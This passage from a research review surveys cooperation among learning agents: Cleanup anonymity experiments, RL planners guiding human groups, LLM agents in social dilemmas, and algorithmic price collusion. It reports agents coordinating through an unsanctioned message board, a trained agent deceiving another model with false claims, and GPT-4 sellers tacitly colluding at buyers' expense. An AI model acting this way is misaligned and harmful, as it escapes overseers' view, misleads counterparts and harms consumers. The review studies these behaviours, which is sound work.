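But small penalties at the end of training don't show that the motive no longer mattered. A fine that everyone avoids collects nothing, yet it may be the only reason they comply. A better test would be to remove the motive from trained agents and let them keep learning. Eccles and colleagues did something similar when they removed the reciprocating partners of an agent that had learned to clean, and its cleaning soon declined.

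The human data can't answer the question either, because the nudge is supposed to act during learning and the participants showed little sign of learning. Groups did not earn significantly more in their last episode than in their first in either condition. The agents, by contrast, had trained for 100 million steps before their test.

### Would other motives predict the effect of anonymity?

Hughes and colleagues argue that earlier models of cooperation in Cleanup would not predict the effect of anonymity. An agent that dislikes inequality responds to how rewards are distributed, and an agent rewarded for social influence responds to changes in what others do, but neither response depends on who the others are. The researchers make the same point about contracts and about agents that match a co-player's niceness.

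The researchers did not train any of those agents under anonymity, and the argument depends on what information the agents receive. The anonymous condition hid both who was who and how much each player had cleaned, and the agents calculated their intrinsic reward from the corrupted version of that information. A motive to keep up with the average can't work well if the average is mostly noise. Inequity-averse agents might fail in the same way if they received noisy reports of what others earned. The drop in cooperation among anonymous agents therefore follows largely from how the researchers represented anonymity, whereas the drop among people is evidence of how people behave.

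The agents also didn't have to discover that cleaning was the behaviour that mattered, because the designers measured it and based the agents' motive on it. Hughes and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that agents might instead learn such a norm from public sanctions, although a group that learns this way can also settle on a pointless rule.

Participants' own answers give some support to the idea that reputation mattered. On a seven-point scale, they rated their concern about what others thought of their cleaning at 4.0 when they were identifiable and 1.8 when they were anonymous. But they may also have cooperated more readily because they knew more about their partners. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a review of research on shared resources, gives both this and concern for others' approval as explanations for why anonymity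 reduces cooperation. The coloured players and the five bars would have encouraged cooperation in both ways.

Even in much simpler games, researchers disagree about why people cooperate. In repeated public goods experiments, contributions usually start high and then fall. Many researchers attribute the fall to fair-minded people who stop giving when others don't give. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, point out that participants usually see both what others gave and what they earned, so they could also be learning that giving loses them money. When Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated the two kinds of information, they found more support for this learning explanation. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* reports that people learned to earn more even when they played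 with computers that chose at random. If the learning explanation is right, some people in these experiments resemble ordinary selfish learners more than agents with a social motive.

### An agent that recommends who should connect

A learned system can also affect how people cooperate without playing the game itself. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a planner that recommends which members of a group should be connected. Groups of 16 people played 15 rounds for real money. In each round, a player either cooperated, which cost 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10, or defected. The planner then suggested making or breaking links, and players could accept or refuse.

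Training such a planner on real groups would take far too long, so the researchers built simulated players and fitted them to data from human groups. A simulated player's chance of cooperating depended on its disposition, how many neighbours it had, and how many of them cooperated. The planner, a neural network designed to process graphs, trained for up to 50 million simulated rounds.

McKee and colleagues then compared it with three alternatives, using 768 participants, some new and some earlier, in 48 groups. Across all conditions, 69.5% of choices were cooperative at the start.

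| Planner | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No changes to the network | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0% |
| Fixed rule that clusters cooperators and separates them from defectors | 11 | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 13 | 77.7% |

The fixed rule comes from earlier research, which assumed that defectors must lose access to cooperators. The learned planner, by contrast, often connected defectors to cooperators, especially in the early rounds. It nearly always recommended links between cooperators and the removal of links between defectors. Cooperators ended up in the centre of the network with many neighbours, while defectors tended to be at the edge with only a few, almost all of whom cooperated.

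A player in such a small neighbourhood gives up less by cooperating, at 0.15 per round with three neighbours compared with 0.50 with ten. Players still earn more by defecting in either case, and under the learned planner, defectors never earned less on average than cooperators. McKee and colleagues suggest that cooperation may have risen anyway because of fairness or conformity, but they didn't test either.

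The researchers tested whether the planner's visible strategy was enough to explain its success. They wrote a simple replacement that used only the two players' last choices and the round number. It recommended cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% of the time in the last. In 14 new groups, it increased cooperation about as much as the neural network did. A planner that produced equally dense networks but ignored players' choices did not prevent cooperation from falling, and one that connected everybody as much as possible made it fall sharply. These follow-up experiments are unusually strong evidence about how a learned policy works, because the researchers turned their explanation into a rule and tested it on people.

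### An agent that allocates a shared resource

In *Scaffolding cooperation*, players could ignore the planner. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) instead gave an agent direct control over a common pool. The pool started at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, the agent divided some or all of it among four players, who each decided how much of their share to return. Returned units grew by 40%, and an empty pool never recovered.

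If each player receives 50 units and returns 36, the pool gets back just over 200 and can last indefinitely. But each unit a player returns adds 1.4 units to the pool, and under equal sharing only a quarter of that, 0.35, comes back to the player in the next round, so keeping the unit is better in the short run.

The researchers' comparison rules gave player i

w · R/4 + (1 − w) · R · cᵢ/Σⱼ cⱼ,

where R is the size of the pool and cᵢ is what player i returned last time. At w = 1 everyone gets the same, and at w = 0 shares are proportional to what players returned. Proportional sharing has a harsh consequence: a player who returns nothing once receives nothing from then on, so has nothing to return. Koster and colleagues compare this to the grim trigger.

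They first trained neural networks to imitate people, using records of 537 games. The agent then learned by allocating resources to these virtual players, with the total that players kept as its reward. In the first experiment with new participants, 40 groups played under each of four rules:

- Under equal sharing, the pool usually collapsed, and only 5% of games reached the 40th round.
- With an even mixture of the two rules (w = 0.5), 30% did.
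- Under proportional sharing, 60% did, but never with all four players still receiving resources.
- Under the learned agent, 65% did, more than half of them with all four players still active. Players also kept far more in total than under any other rule, and more equally than under proportional sharing.

The agent shared almost equally when the pool was full, but when the pool was low it favoured players who returned more. It often cut off players who returned little, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. This resembles the forgiving versions of tit-for-tat. Although the agent's reward didn't include equality, among games that lasted to the end, those with higher totals were also more equal.

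Koster and colleagues then wrote a formula to imitate this behaviour, with w = (R/200)²². Because the exponent is high, sharing stays nearly proportional until the pool is almost full. At 90% of the pool's maximum, w is about 0.10, and at 95% it is about 0.32. With 40 groups per rule, the formula did as well as the agent and divided the gains more equally. In a later comparison with 80 groups each, total earnings were higher under a retrained agent than under the formula, but again with more inequality.

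The players nevertheless preferred the formula. They rated it fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. Part of this preference may come from the instructions, because the researchers told players how the formula worked but only what the learned agent aimed to achieve.

In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row. Their earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained agent but fell under proportional sharing, even though players in the latter condition had been told how to keep the pool going. The agent's advantage therefore didn't depend on players being new to it. All participants came from Britain and the United States, and in every experiment they had to accept the agent's allocations.

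### Simulated people and real ones

Both planners change the conditions under which people decide, without making the people themselves altruistic. What each planner learns depends on how its simulated people behave. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) trains a similar allocator for networks of overlapping pools entirely in simulation. Its players change strategy by the Fermi rule, which makes them more likely to copy another player the more that player earns. In the networks that McKee and colleagues studied, defectors earned at least as much as cooperators, so players following this rule would tend to copy defectors, but the real participants moved towards cooperation.

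Simulated players trained on human data can do better. Koster and colleagues used virtual players to predict how people would behave under the formula, although none of the training games had included it. They still needed games with real people to confirm the prediction, and virtual players trained only to copy decisions could not have shown which rule people would consider fair.

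## Language-model agents and pricing algorithms in use

Koster and colleagues' virtual players learned from the records of 537 games. A language model learns from a far larger record of human behaviour, including stories of loyalty and betrayal and explanations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and its developers usually then train it to be helpful. If two such models cooperate, their cooperation may be a response to the game's incentives, or it may reproduce something they learned before the game began. It is therefore harder to call emergent than cooperation learned in Cleanup by a network that started with random weights.

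Researchers can disguise a game to reduce the influence of what a model has read. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, removed the name "Prisoner's Dilemma" from their prompts and called the two actions A and B. A model may still recognise the game from its payoffs. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested models on four dilemmas and found that the models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, perhaps because it is simple or because it appears so often in training text. According to research summarised in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), a different story around the same payoffs can greatly change a model's strategy.

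### Cooperation before and after post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people or a scoring system prefer. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of seven families of small open models from before, during and after post-training. Copies of each version played 200 rounds against one another, with access to either the previous two rounds or the previous forty.

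With forty rounds visible, later versions of the models cooperated less on average than earlier ones in all six two-action games, the opposite of what we would expect if training for helpfulness made models cooperative. In a three-player donation game, the pretrained models cooperated about 54% of the time and the fully trained ones about 10%. Showing models forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point before post-training, 8 points after training on demonstrations, and 11 points after the final stage.

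However, the pretrained models may not have been especially cooperative. In the donation game, they cooperated about half the time, and this rate hardly changed when the benefit of cooperating fell, so they may barely have responded to the payoffs. Post-training may have made the models better at identifying defection as the choice with the higher payoff. This would fit evidence reviewed in *The Memory Curse* (2026) that models trained to reason can cooperate less than others.

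A trained tendency to agree is also one proposed explanation for an incident in 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how OpenAI agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, and i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that one agent gave up its own run for the group after repeated encouragement from others. Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, suggests that the agent may have yielded to pressure because of its training, followed examples of self-sacrifice in human writing, or learned from rewards for group success. A single case can't show which explanation is right, since all three would produce the same behaviour, or how often agents in the same position refuse. Separating the explanations would take repeated trials with models that differ in only one of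 these respects.

### Selfish instructions and four mechanisms

CoopEval avoids part of this problem by telling every model to maximise its own points. It then tests which rules of the game lead models with selfish instructions to cooperate. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Traveler's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game and a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds.

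In the unmodified games, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected, whether or not it reasoned first. Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. The table gives the models' average payoff on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

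| Mechanism | How it works | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One round | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, longer record | As below, plus the records of the partner's earlier partners | 23% | Not tested |
| Reputation, short record | New partners each round, whose recent actions are visible | 32% | Not tested |
| Repetition | Same partner, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% | 99% |
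| Mediation | Players may let a mediator with a published plan choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | Payments between players depend on their actions | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues show that each of these mechanisms can support full cooperation between selfish players. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 50%. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, as in the ordinary repeated game.

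Reputation worked badly because the models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record yet, which removes the reward for earning a good reputation. They also cooperated more when further rounds became less likely, the opposite of what a selfish player should do. Under the other mechanisms, their written reasoning most often referred to their own payoff and to equilibrium play, as expected from their instructions.

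In the unmodified games, selection eliminated the more cooperative models, as it would eliminate unconditional altruists. When the games included repetition, mediation or contracts, models that cooperated conditionally earned more and displaced those that handled these mechanisms poorly.

The models wrote the contract terms themselves and voted on one another's proposals, so they had more to work out than the smaller agents that Christoffersen and colleagues trained to sign contracts. One good proposal was usually enough for everyone to cooperate. The gains were uneven. Gemini without reasoning averaged 114% under contracts, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation, while Claude averaged 56%. As in the earlier experiments, the game enforced every contract automatically.

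### Training language models to play

Piche and colleagues tested what happens when reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters, which a selfish instruction does not do. They trained several open models on three repeated two-player games with a standard algorithm, which plays a batch of games and then makes choices that scored above the batch average more likely. The models became greedy in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model initially scored above the payoff for mutual defection and ended close to it. Selfish training eroded whatever cooperative habits the models started with, just as it teaches small networks to defect.

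One of the games, Trust-and-Split, requires conversation. In each round, two players divide ten coins, worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. The players exchange messages about how much they value the coins, then each names the number it wants. If both always ask for all ten, they get five each and average 27.5 points over many rounds. If the coins always go to the player who values them more, they average 50. Models trained on their own reward truthfully told each other how much they valued the coins, then both asked for all ten.

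Piche and colleagues next adapted Advantage Alignment, one of the learning-aware methods discussed earlier, to a 7-billion-parameter model called Qwen 2.5. An action's advantage measures how much better it turned out than the usual result. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to its advantage for the agent, Aₜ. Advantage Alignment uses

Aₜ + βγBₜ Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏAₖ,

where Bₜ is the action's advantage for the partner, the sum runs over the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds k, and β sets the strength of the extra term. If recent rounds went well for the agent, training reinforces actions that help the partner. If they went badly, it reinforces actions that hurt the partner. Reciprocity is thus close to the surface of the learning rule, although the designer never specifies which actions count as cooperative.

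The resulting agents cooperated with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma and stopped cooperating after one round with a player that always defected. In Trust-and-Split, they averaged 41.6 points with each other. Against greedy agents, they earned 26.2 points while the greedy agents earned 30.0. Agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards earned 17.5 against greedy agents, who earned 50.6.

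In a tougher test, the researchers froze one model and trained a new selfish agent against it. Rock-paper-scissors decides which player values the coins more in this game, and the new agent learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning, partly by making false claims such as that scissors beat rock. The new agent learned to cooperate when it was trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent. But two of the eight training runs with Advantage Alignment ended in greedy play, and when the researchers tried the method on a model from another family, all three runs broke down. The trained agents also played only the game they had trained on, so the results don't show that they learned to reciprocate in general.

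In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. One version received a utilitarian reward, the sum of both players' payoffs. Another lost reward whenever it broke a norm against defecting on a partner that had just cooperated. Both rewards were designed to favour cooperating with a cooperator. The researchers then tested both versions on four other matrix games.

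The norm carried over, so the model still avoided defecting against cooperators. The utilitarian model also kept cooperating, even where cooperation did harm. It had apparently learned to pick the cooperative action rather than work out which action produced the highest total payoff. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to prove that a moral framework generalises. The utilitarian result supports that objection, because a model that has only learned to choose one action can appear to follow a principle until the payoffs change.

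*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trains GPT-4o by imitation instead of reward. The training examples are the best choices of two imaginary players, one purely selfish and one morally motivated, in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first. So cooperation in that game shows only that the model copied its examples.

Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, tried to prevent exploitation and harmful cooperation together. Their reward is

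u − λₑe − λ꜀c − λₓx,

where u is the agent's own payoff, e is how much hostile opponents gain at its expense, c is its tendency to collude, and x is the harm to others. The designer sets the three weights λ for each game. Before this stage, two small models studied about 32,000 example games played by hand-picked strategies, which for the Prisoner's Dilemma included tit-for-tat and the grim trigger.

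In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the measure of exploitation for Qwen 3.5 fell from 5.0 to 3.1 after the examples and to 1.25 after reinforcement learning, while the measure for Gemma 4 barely changed. In a negotiation game, the examples made Gemma far too accommodating, and reinforcement learning corrected most of this.

It is unclear how much the penalties contributed to these results. The algorithm compares the reward from each sampled game with the average for games against the same opponent, so a penalty applied equally to all those games cancels out. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe calculating the penalty for exploitation separately for each game, but their published pseudocode subtracts the same total penalty from every game's reward. The models were also tested on the games they had trained on, against a fixed range of opponents.

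### Sellers that cooperate at buyers' expense

The penalty for collusion exists because cooperation among the players can harm everyone else. Two sellers that both keep their prices high are cooperating in the same sense as two players who cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gives up the extra sales it could win by undercutting the other, and both earn more at the buyers' expense. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers never communicate or make an agreement. Competition authorities find it difficult to deal with because the law mainly prohibits agreements.

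Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, asked whether Q-learning algorithms would discover it on their own. In their main simulation, two sellers offered similar products that cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither seller gains by changing its price alone, was about 1.47. A single owner of both products would charge about 1.92. If the sellers had only these two prices, the researchers' demand formula would give the following profits, multiplied here by 100:

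| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 1.92 | 34, 34 | 12, 37 |
| Charge 1.47 | 37, 12 | 22, 22 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the high price is cooperation. The actual algorithms chose among 15 prices, saw both sellers' prices from the previous period, and learned only from their own profit, with a discount factor of 0.95. The grim trigger would deter even the most tempting price cut, to about 1.66, with a discount factor of only about 0.39.

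Across a wide range of learning rates and exploration settings, the algorithms ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a single owner would earn above the competitive level. The figure was 85% with the main settings, but fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since algorithms that learn badly might also overcharge. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one trained algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its own price in response, and both then returned to their earlier prices over several periods. In most cases, the algorithm that cut first lost money overall. The algorithms had learned this pattern of punishment and forgiveness from profit alone, without a rule from their designers. The proof that Q-learners can reach win-stay, lose-shift covers a simpler version of the same process.

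### Slow learning and familiar rivals

The algorithms needed about 850,000 periods on average to settle. At one price change a day, that would take more than 2,300 years, and at one a minute, about a year and seven months. Calvano and colleagues point out that a company could train its algorithm in a simulation first. Faster methods also exist. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hettich (2021) found that deep Q-networks learned to collude much sooner than algorithms that store their estimates in a table.

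But a pricing algorithm trained in simulation will face unfamiliar rivals when it is put to use. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, moved trained pricing algorithms into new test environments and found that collusion consistently broke down. Collusion persisted when they limited the strategies available to the algorithms, which reduced how closely each could adapt to its training partner. Results from pricing algorithms tested only with their training partners therefore have the same weakness as scores from Cleanup groups that play only with their own members.

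Prices also depend on how the algorithms learn. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compared algorithms that update their estimate only for the price they charged with algorithms that also work out what other prices would have earned. The first kind reached high prices, while the second came much closer to competitive prices. Some of the high prices in simulations may therefore come from poor estimates of what undercutting would earn, the same flaw that lets Q-learners without memory cooperate. The price-cut experiment is the best evidence that poor estimates don't fully explain the high prices Calvano and colleagues found, because their algorithms responded to what their rival charged.

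### German petrol stations

It is hard to tell whether anything similar happens in real markets, because companies rarely disclose how they set prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used detailed price records from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations whose behaviour changed abruptly in several ways at about the same time, such as how often they changed prices, by how much, and how quickly they responded to a nearby competitor.

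Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its brand, since a decision at headquarters depends less on conditions at any one station. They then compared margins, the difference between retail price and wholesale cost.

Adoption raised margins by about 9% on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted, and rose by about 28% if both did. This pattern fits tacit collusion, which requires a rival that responds to price cuts and can be trusted to keep its own price high. It is hard to explain by better demand prediction alone, which should have benefited stations without competitors too. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, as expected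 if the algorithms needed time to learn.

The study can't show what the algorithms learned, or whether they learned at all. It may have misclassified some stations, and the software might contain a hand-written rule for matching competitors' prices. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that simple algorithms that react quickly to a rival can raise prices without any collusive punishment. The year's delay is evidence against a rule that worked from the first day, but managers could have spent that year adjusting its settings. The petrol data provide good evidence that widespread adoption weakened competition, but much weaker evidence that the algorithms learned to collude on their own.

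### Language models as sellers

The objection about slow learning does not apply to language models, because they have already been trained on text about price wars. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent had access to past prices and profits and kept notes for itself. The researchers instructed the agents to maximise long-run profit but did not tell any of them to collude. The agents reached prices well above the competitive level within runs of 300 periods, with no change to the model's parameters.

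Small differences in the instructions had a large effect on prices. Agents charged less when reminded that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume than when told not to undermine profitability, though both groups charged more than the competitive price. The agents also wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid price wars, and the researchers found evidence that this concern contributed to the high prices. A company could therefore cause collusion with an instruction that never mentions the competitor.
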